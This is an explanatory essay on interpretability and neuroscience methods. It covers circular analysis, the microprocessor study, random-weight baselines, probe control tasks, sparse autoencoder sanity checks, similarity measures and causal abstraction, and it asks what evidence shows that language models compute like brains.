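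A related mistake is circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to select something and to measure it. Suppose none of the units in Llama 3 8B preferred sentences to non-words. Their *t* values would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1, and the top 1% would average about 2.7. A researcher who reported this average as the strength of the model's language units would be reporting chance variation, and the same units would average about zero on new sentences.

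The distortion can also affect a comparison that the researchers didn't use for selection. MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, describes a simulation of a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C or D. The researchers selected voxels that responded more to A than to D. In the same data, these voxels also responded significantly more to A than to B, because the selection had favoured voxels in which noise raised the response to A. When the researchers selected the region with independent data, this false difference disappeared.

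Choosing groups after seeing the results can have the same effect. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neurons whose firing shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then split them into those that fired little at the start and those that fired a lot. The first group seems to increase its firing, but this can happen because neurons with an unusually low first measurement tend to be closer to average on the second.

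*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) checked 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%). Some of those 57 papers may still have been right, since a strong effect can survive some distortion, but their readers couldn't tell how much of an effect came from the way the data were selected.

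Interpretability researchers can easily avoid circular analysis by selecting units on one set of sentences and testing them on another. The search for lesions that produce aphasia-like speech is more vulnerable to this problem because it selected lesions by their outcome. Hoel makes a similar-sounding complaint, that the J-lens finds what it was built to find, but new data wouldn't answer it because it is about how the lens is defined, not about noise.

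### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether standard neuroscience methods would reveal how a system works if researchers avoided all these statistical mistakes and could record everything. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip from the Apple I. Its three "behaviours" were starting up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

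Engineers know how this chip works at every level. It reads an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in the chip's registers, which are small internal stores. The adding circuit consists of one-bit adders, each of which sums two bits and produces a carry, so the chip adds like the column adder that carries a 1.

The researchers first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors that only one game needed perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happened to use while starting up and the others didn't. A neuroscientist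 who got this result from a brain might wrongly conclude that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

They also looked at the wiring and recorded the activity of every transistor, treating each switch from off to on as a neuron's spike. The wiring analysis sorted transistors into several types by their connections, although the chip has only one physical type. The analyses of activity gave a mixture of correct, trivial and misleading results:

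| Analysis | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The five examples in the paper had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Correlating transistors with each other | Weak correlations between pairs but strong ones across large groups, as in brains | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
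| Averaging activity over a region, as fMRI does | Brain-like rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | Each influences the other |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

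None of these analyses found the adders. One reason is that starting a game uses many operations at once, so no experiment isolated addition. Another is that the researchers had no method for finding a hierarchy in which transistors form gates and gates form adders. Jonas and Kording note that they could have searched for an adder if they had known to look for one.

The chip's activity looked brain-like, which may be the most important result for the question of whether networks compute like brains. It had spike trains, rhythms and correlations like those in real recordings, but nobody thinks the chip processes information as a brain does. Such resemblances are therefore very weak evidence of a shared algorithm. An encoding model is a more demanding comparison because it has to predict the brain's response to each particular word or sentence.

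### How neuroscientists replied

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some in the audience said they'd had the same idea years earlier, and others said the work attacked a straw man. Improbable Research's *How well scientists understand how to figure out how the brain works…* (2016) quotes a post on the blog The Elusive Self that called the findings "humbling for a neuroscientist". Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory agreed with the main point, that researchers can assign functions to brain areas without understanding how the brain computes.

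Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and chips "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, have circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their own connections as they learn. A chip also runs separate software, while in the brain, Sejnowski says, "the software is the hardware". This last difference especially weakens the lesion result, because the same transistors serve any program and we shouldn't expect them to specialise in one game. Neurons that change with experience might well specialise in a task. However, backup circuits make lesions harder to interpret in a brain than in a chip.

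*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, by a neuroscientist who writes as vigji, extends this objection to language models. Engineers designed the levels of a computer to be independent, so that a programmer needn't think about transistors. Brains and trained networks develop by many small adjustments to the same parts that produce the behaviour, so those parts come to reflect things in the outside world much more directly than transistors do. Nobody finds transistors that stand for a particular person or concept, but neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to a particular celebrity, and interpretability researchers have found units and directions for particular concepts that they can use to steer a model.

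This is a good reason to expect neuroscience methods to work better on language models than on the microprocessor. But it also means that any system that learns gradually should develop readable representations, whatever steps it uses, so finding them in both brains and models is only weak evidence that the two share an algorithm. vigji similarly notes that researchers can find internal variables in brains and models, and sometimes change behaviour by changing them, but can't yet thoroughly explain how either system produces a given outcome.

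### Advantages of studying a model

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a model, rerun the model on the same input, or change one word of the input and see exactly what else changes. They can also generate as much new data as they need to avoid circular analysis and false positives like those in the dead salmon study.

Researchers can also undo an intervention on a neural network, which allows a test that no doctor could perform on a patient. In *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (2026), researchers damage a language model, infer the damage from the errors it makes when naming pictures, and apply the inferred damage to a fresh copy. If the copy makes the same errors, the inferred damage is enough to explain them.

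Jonas and Kording had nearly all these advantages with the chip but still didn't find out how it worked. They lacked a way to make it perform one operation at a time and a hypothesis about what to look for. Language model researchers often have both, as in the arithmetic experiments on Claude, where they guessed which intermediate values it used and replaced them with others. Replacing a value is also more informative than destroying a part, because researchers can predict a particular new answer, whereas after a lesion they can usually predict only failure.

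The studies of functional divisions also partly guard against the Donkey Kong transistor mistake. Jonas and Kording doubted that their lesion results would carry over to other games. Han and colleagues tested whether neurons selected on one task also mattered for other tasks in the same domain, and on average they did.

### What the comparison with imaging leaves out

Brain researchers, however, can more easily combine results across subjects. BrainMap can pool hundreds of studies because a location in one person's brain roughly corresponds to the same location in another's. The numbering of a language model's units is arbitrary, so unit 500 in one model has no particular counterpart in another model trained from a different starting point. Researchers therefore have no shared map for building up rates like Poldrack's across models.

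Interpretability researchers don't agree on what counts as a part of a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists breaking a network into simpler parts as the first step in reverse engineering it, and researchers have variously used single neurons, attention heads, circuits, and directions such as those of the J-lens. Different choices can lead to different conclusions. For example, one way of selecting neurons missed those that respond most strongly to a particular number. Neuroscientists haven't settled on the brain's units beyond the neuron either. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like a chip's. But neuroscientists can at least start with cells and anatomical areas, which exist whatever method they use.

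The most serious disadvantage concerns the prior. Human behaviour, people's own reports and a century and a half of research on brain damage give researchers good reason to think that people reading a story in a scanner are understanding language. Poldrack recommends adding such behavioural evidence to strengthen a reverse inference. In one of his examples, researchers found more activity in certain areas when people considered personal moral dilemmas, and inferred that emotion was involved. People also took longer to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge, which fits an emotional conflict and so supports the inference.

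A language model's good performance doesn't establish that it uses the human process, because it learned from human text and could have found another way to produce similar text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates how different models and people can be with a model 1% of the size of GPT-3 that predicts the next token better than people do. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model and a person use the same process for a task and then use the model's activity to confirm it. They need evidence that would be different if the model used a different process.

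Researchers also need a case where they know the process is absent. The salmon was useful because everyone agrees that a dead fish can't recognise emotions. For a language model, Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights.

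## Whether the methods find structure in networks that have learned nothing

A language model whose weights have been replaced with random ones has the same architecture but has learned nothing. If an interpretability method finds much the same structure in both the original and the random model, that structure doesn't come from training, so it isn't evidence that the model learned to compute like a brain. Méloux and colleagues list many methods that have produced plausible explanations of random networks. They call these results dead salmon artifacts, after the fMRI study.

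Some early cases involved attribution methods, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the resulting maps still looked sensible after they randomised a network's weights. Searches for circuits can go wrong too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found several different circuits that could each reproduce a small network's behaviour, and the later paper reports that this happens even with random networks. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal interventions have had similar problems.

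Some methods can distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) compared attribution maps for a weather-forecasting network with maps for five copies with random weights. The random copies' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained network's maps.

### Why random networks contain readable information

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a BERT model with random weights. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged each sentence's activations. A simple probe could then predict better than chance whether a new sentence was positive or negative.

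This is possible because a random network largely preserves its input. Suppose *x* is a vector describing a sentence, and a linear probe with weights *w* reads its sentiment as *w* · *x*. A layer then multiplies *x* by a random square matrix *R*. Almost every such matrix has an inverse, so a probe on the layer's output can use the weights (*R*⁻¹)ᵀ*w* and get exactly the same answer:

((*R*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*) · (*Rx*) = *w* · *x*

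Random matrices also roughly preserve distances. With suitable scaling, the squared distance between two inputs typically changes by a fraction of about √(2/*n*), where *n* is the number of outputs. For *n* = 768, the size of a BERT activation, this is about 5%, so similar inputs stay similar.

Real layers also have nonlinear steps, which could lose information, but a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely produces different activations for different inputs.

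In the film reviews, the random network gives each word an arbitrary vector, so the average of a sentence's vectors depends on which words it contains. After enough labelled examples, the probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with negative reviews. The probe gets the words from the text and their link to sentiment from the labels, so BERT needn't contribute any knowledge of language. Untrained models' brain scores have a similar explanation, since those networks pass on sentence length and position.

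### Probes that learn the task themselves

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a task a powerful probe can learn by itself. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 labels at random and kept it the same throughout the text, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is

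selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that correctly predicts 97% of the real labels and 92% of the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points. Its 97% accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech, because the probe does almost as well on labels that have nothing to do with grammar.

Hewitt and Liang got nearly these figures from a common type of probe:

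| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with a large hidden layer was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its extra flexibility mostly helped it memorise labels.

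Selectivity can also change which layer seems best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may make words easier to identify, which helps with both tasks.

But selectivity doesn't measure exactly how much of the accuracy is due to the model. A probe that can memorise random labels doesn't necessarily rely on memorising for the real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets the labels by prompting the model. The method scored 74% on random labels, only 20 points below its score on real ones, although another test in the paper had suggested that it was unusually unlikely to learn the task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. These labels depend on the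 identity of the word, which the model does represent.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, presents them as a check on probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when inserted into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

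### Interventions that are too flexible

Sutter and colleagues found that even an intervention can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In their texts, two people, such as Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the model has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm they tested records the order of the names in an intermediate variable and uses it in the next step to choose the answer.

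To look for this variable, they trained an alignment map, which converts an activation into new coordinates. They copied some of these coordinates from one text's activation to another's, converted the result back into an activation and let the model finish its computation. If the model uses the algorithm and those coordinates hold the variable, the model's answer should change in the same way as the algorithm's would if the variable were copied.

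When the map from activations to variables was itself a flexible neural network, it produced the predicted answers in 100% of tests on random models, which can't do the task. Training the map to produce those answers allowed it to learn which activations make the rest of the network give each name. A linear map scored close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. Requiring a linear map therefore helps distinguish trained models from random ones, but it assumes that models represent such variables linearly, which may not always be true.

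The concept swaps in Claude are less vulnerable to this problem. They were linear, and Gurnee and colleagues calculated the directions from averages over other text instead of training them to produce the expected answers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each dictionary entry, called a latent, will stand for one concept. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights.

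The researchers scored a sample of 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether marks in other passages correctly showed where the latent was active. In many settings, latents from trained and random models got similar scores, especially in the larger models. The scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the method doesn't always find interpretable latents.

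One possible explanation is that random layers preserve sparse structure in the text. If an input is *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are directions and only a few numbers in *z* are nonzero, then multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same few numbers are active, so an autoencoder may still find them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, but they leave open which effect matters more.

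The latents differed between random and trained models. In a random model, one latent responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", which have only the token in common. A latent in the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, while in random models most latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still fit their descriptions well.

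So the standard scores missed a real difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. According to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automatic scoring method.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. They report that these partly random autoencoders match fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding a latent that tracks a given concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

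Most of these close matches come from a version in which the directions weren't really random, because training could move them as long as their cosine similarity to the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. At a similarity of 0.8, a direction of length 1 has a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, and training can choose where that component points. A random direction in the 2,304 dimensions of the main model would typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02 to any particular concept, so training could still increase that similarity a lot.

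One type of autoencoder with completely fixed directions scored 0.57–0.62 on editing facts, compared with 0.72–0.74 for the normal version. But it could match the normal version at finding a latent that tracks a concept, with both scoring 0.70 in one setting. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on the concept-tracking test, but they don't show that learned directions are no better than random ones.

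### Testing an explanation against alternatives

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as an estimate, like the estimate of a drug's effect in a clinical trial. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure error. They would then report the estimate's uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives, such as a random network.

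To do this, researchers run the same analysis on *B* random copies of the network and count how many score at least as well as the trained one. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to reach a threshold of 0.05.

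Méloux and colleagues compared trained networks with random copies on three probing tasks, using 100 copies for each task. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from the random copies. The gap between trained and random networks grew in later layers, and the test used only 1,000 sentences, so the result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

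The third task was to predict the coordinates of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained token vectors, which already explained about 45% of the variance. After the vectors passed through the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations better than the random copies. Most of the geographical information was therefore in the token vectors, but the trained layers contributed some.

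### Choosing a baseline

Different baselines answer different objections:

| Objection | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The input and the architecture are enough to produce the result | The same network with random weights |
| The layers only pass on what the token vectors contain | Trained token vectors with random layers |
| The probe learned the labels by itself | Random labels for each word |
| The score could arise by chance, with no link between activations and labels | Shuffled labels |
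| A known confound, such as position, explains the result | Labels shuffled only among inputs that share the confound |
| Any change this large would have the same effect | Random directions or units, equal in size and number |

Passing one of these tests doesn't answer the other objections. The probe on random BERT, for example, would probably pass a test with shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between the words and their sentiment, so accuracy should fall to chance even though the network has learned nothing. Some baselines can't test certain claims. Méloux and colleagues suggest applying a random rotation to a layer's activations, but a linear probe can undo it. The rotation can test claims about individual units, because it mixes them together.

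*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests 141 hypotheses about models trained on biological data. It describes the choice of baseline as one of its most consequential decisions. Its strictest test compares each result with the highest threshold set by any baseline.

Random baselines also have to match the discovered circuits in size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often two reasonable analyses of the same behaviour lead to different claims about a circuit. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed for 27% of pairs of discovered circuits and 42% of pairs of random ones. The overall figures were 73% and 68%, which makes the discovered circuits look less reliable than chance, but random circuits with at least 1,000 connections lower the second figure because they touch every component of the model and so always lead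 to the same claim.

Even matching the number of available features may not be enough for a fair comparison. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), a trained sparse autoencoder had 328 features that affected the model's output. Replacing its encoder, the part that decides which features are active, with a random one raised the count to 3,040. The random encoder activated nearly all of the roughly 16,000 features, while the trained one left most inactive.

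### Learned structure and brain-like structure

A model that beats a random network has learned something, but that may not resemble anything in the brain. For example, the Pythia model's layers make the location of places easier to read, but this doesn't show whether people represent geography the same way. The same caution applies to the layer order that Raugel and colleagues found only in trained models, since other systems that learn to process language might show it too.

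A model that doesn't beat a random network may still share a representation with the brain. Méloux and colleagues warn that the layers of BERT that failed their test for parts of speech may still contain that information, since the token vectors already contain much of it. A brain could also get some of its information directly from the words.

A random network is also a poor baseline for testing which algorithm a trained network uses, because the random network usually can't do the task. For example, a probe for numbers arranged on a circle should score higher on both the Clock and the Pizza networks than on random copies of them, so the comparison wouldn't distinguish the two algorithms.

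## Whether different mechanisms can give the same measurements

Even if a match between a model and a brain beats every baseline, it may not show how either system works. The match identifies a mechanism only if no other plausible mechanism would have produced the same measurements. Statisticians similarly call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value.

### Arguing backwards from a prediction

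In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) reconstruct an argument that they find in many comparisons of networks and brains. Its first premise is that if a model correlates with human brain data, then it does what humans do. Its second premise is that a particular model correlates with such data. The conclusion is that this model does what humans do.

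The argument is valid, but they think the first premise is false and that researchers don't really believe it. If it were true, a model that fails to do what people do couldn't correlate with brain data. But networks that recognise objects can mistake an altered photograph of a panda for a gibbon when people can't see the alteration. Researchers who learn of such failures usually propose to train or design the network differently, rather than concluding that it never correlated with the visual cortex.

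The reverse premise, that a model's activity will correlate with brain data if the model does what the brain does, is much more plausible. But inferring from this premise and a correlation that the model does what the brain does is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare two clocks with identical faces, one with cogs inside and one with a microchip. You can predict the hands of either clock perfectly from the other, but you can't learn from one how the other works. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function.

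Scientists could reply that they aren't offering a deductive proof. A successful prediction supports a hypothesis if that result was less likely under rival hypotheses, as in the calculation for Broca's area. Guest and Martin allow for this, and approve of papers that say a match "may" indicate a shared process. Brain scores can therefore still be evidence despite the fallacy, but how much a score supports a mechanism depends on how well other mechanisms would have scored.

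### Two measures of similarity

An encoding model is only one way to compare two systems. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts by measuring, within each system, how far apart the activity is for every pair of inputs. It then correlates the two sets of distances:

RSA = corr(*d*<sub>X</sub>(*i*, *j*), *d*<sub>Y</sub>(*i*, *j*)) over all pairs of inputs *i* and *j*

This removes the need to match units in one system with units in the other. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the measure in the dispute over Claude's three bands of layers, has the same advantage. In its linear form it is

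CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where *X* and *Y* have a row for each input and a column for each unit, every column averages zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose system *X* represents four hours by their positions on a clock face, and system *Y* keeps only the horizontal position:

| Hour | System *X* | System *Y* |
|---|---|---|
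| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 12 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 9 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 6 | (0, −1) | 0 |

A regression from *X* to *Y* is perfect, because it only needs to copy *X*'s first number. A regression from *Y* to *X* recovers the first of *X*'s two numbers exactly and the second not at all. For CKA, *Y*ᵀ*X* is (2, 0), *X*ᵀ*X* has 2s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and *Y*ᵀ*Y* is 2, so the result is 4 / (√8 × 2) = 0.71.

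RSA compares the distances between pairs of hours in the two systems. In *X*, opposite hours are 2 apart and neighbouring hours are √2 apart. In *Y*, 3 and 9 are 2 apart, 12 and 6 are 0 apart, and every other pair is 1 apart. The correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 0, though it would be 0.38 with squared distances. So the same activity gives a perfect match, a fairly good one or none, depending on the measure. Regression tests whether a linear function of one system's activity can predict the other's, while RSA and CKA test whether the two systems arrange their inputs similarly overall.

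### Can a score recover a known network?

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested how well such scores identify a system's design. They started from the finding that networks with very different designs predict activity in the macaque visual cortex about equally well. Outside V1, the first area of the visual cortex, the networks' scores had a standard deviation below 0.03. Either the designs are equally good models of the cortex, or the scores don't distinguish better models from worse ones.

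To test this, researchers replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew, and asked which of six candidate networks matched it best. One candidate always had the same design as that network, though in nearly every case the two had started training from different random weights. The others included networks that use convolution (which applies the same small filter across an image), a recurrent network and a transformer. The recordings had no noise and covered 3,000 units per layer, which are much better conditions than in any brain experiment.

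With regression, the right design had the highest median score at most layers, but a wrong design scored highest at several layers of three of the target networks. In the most worrying error, a recurrent network, CORnet-S, best predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist with that result might conclude that the brain area has recurrent connections. On the same data, CKA identified the right design for every target, though sometimes only by a small margin. The margin grew when the researchers used every unit.

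A more realistic test excluded the exact design from the candidates and checked only whether the methods could identify its type, since no one expects a candidate to match the brain in every detail. The researchers compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three targets. The difference between the two types was not significant at 15 of the targets' layers with CKA and at 10 with regression. The right design was easier to identify with photographs and realistic objects than with textures and noise, even in early layers.

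AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicts responses in the macaque visual cortex about as well as it predicts those of another AlexNet. This suggests that prediction scores may be close to the limit of what we can learn from them, so an even higher score would be little evidence that a model has the brain's design.

These experiments used images, not language, and they tested whether measurements could distinguish architectures rather than algorithms. Two architectures can carry out the same steps, so confusing them isn't always a mistake about computation. Copies of one architecture can also learn different steps. A fairer test needs networks whose algorithms are known.

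### Two networks that add in different ways

The small networks in *The Clock and the Pizza* come close to giving the same measurements with different mechanisms. They learned to add modulo 59, as if on a clock face with 59 hours. A transformer whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally learned the Pizza algorithm, and one with ordinary attention learned the Clock algorithm. Both place each number *a* on a circle at an angle proportional to *a*. The Clock network then adds the two angles, while the Pizza network finds which pair of slices of the circle contains the midpoint between the two points.

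For each possible answer *c*, the algorithms produce these scores:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both are normally highest when *c* is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, where *w* is 30°, three sums that all come to 2 show the difference:

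| Sum | Clock score for 2 | Pizza score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 + 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their midpoint is the centre, which is in no slice. The real Pizza network mostly avoids this problem because 59 is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite. It also combines several circles with different values of *w*, so one circle can compensate for pairs of numbers that another handles poorly.

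Many measurements can't distinguish the two networks. Both reach perfect accuracy and arrange the numbers in circles. If each used a single circle with the same *w*, CKA between their number vectors would be 1, even though their algorithms differ. Two Clock networks with different values of *w* use the same algorithm, but CKA between them would generally be 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated across the 59 numbers. A linear regression between them would fail too.

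The number vectors come before the step where the algorithms diverge, so one might hope that later activations would settle the matter. In the ideal versions of the algorithms, both end up with a vector that points at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*). In the Clock network its length is always 1, while in the Pizza network it is |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. Over all pairs of numbers, this length averages about 2/π and its square averages 1/2. CKA is then

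(2/π)² / (1/2) ≈ 0.81

This is below 1, but most researchers who got 0.81 from a brain comparison would be delighted.

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. First, they grouped sums by *a* − *b* and measured how much the score for the right answer varied within a group, relative to its variation over all sums. This ratio was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network, as expected if only the Pizza scores depend strongly on *a* − *b*. Second, they calculated how the scores would respond to a small change in the vector for *a* or for *b*. The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors, so changing either one should have the same effect, whereas the Clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.

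Finally, they restricted each network to one circle at a time. The Pizza network's accuracy fell to 33% on its main circle, and it failed completely at certain differences between *a* and *b*. The Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests how well each formula fits the Pizza network's output scores. For one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75.4%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock algorithm might have accepted 75% as strong support for it. Brain scores are usually much lower than 75%, and researchers rarely have a specific rival algorithm to compare.

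Networks can also learn algorithms other than Clock and Pizza. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for future work.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

An intervention should be better evidence than a similarity score or a probe because it tests what the system uses. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare a probe to equipment that reads a word from the ripples its letters make in a pond, even though the pond doesn't use the word.

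Causal abstraction is a way to test a whole algorithm by intervention. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables with rules connecting them, and pairs each variable with some part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

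τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>)

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching change to the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. In words, changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

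Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. One algorithm has two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, the first pair of inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, feeds two units:

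*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

If the inputs are the same, both units are 0. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the units are also 1 and 0. So "the first pair matches" translates to *h*₁ = *h*₂.

To test this, researchers run the network on two matching pairs, for which the right answer is "alike". They then replace *h*₁ and *h*₂ with the values these have on an input whose first pair differs. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing the first variable from "matches" to "differs" and leaving the second at "matches", so the answer should become "not alike". This swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

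Trained networks rarely dedicate units to a single variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) explains that a method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation *R* of the activation *h* and pairs the variable with a few coordinates of *Rh*. Geiger and colleagues report that researchers used this method to find the two-step algorithm in a trained network after failing to find it in any set of individual units.

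### How many explanations pass

An algorithm that passes the swap test may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is true. They chose a network this small so that they could check a vast number of explanations. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to work out "at least one is true" and "both are true", and answer yes if only the first holds. Another is to work out "only A is true" and "only B is true", and answer yes if either holds.

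Researchers tested two candidate algorithms, and both passed every swap, with 159 different pairings of their variables with the network's activations. The researchers also started from the network instead of from an algorithm, searching for parts that could compute XOR by themselves. They found 85, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four functions.

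These counts exaggerate the problem for comparisons with brains. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations, but a model and a brain could share an algorithm even if they carry it out in different places. XOR also has only four possible inputs, far fewer than language, which leaves few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation. Still, both candidate algorithms passed the tests, and nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks.

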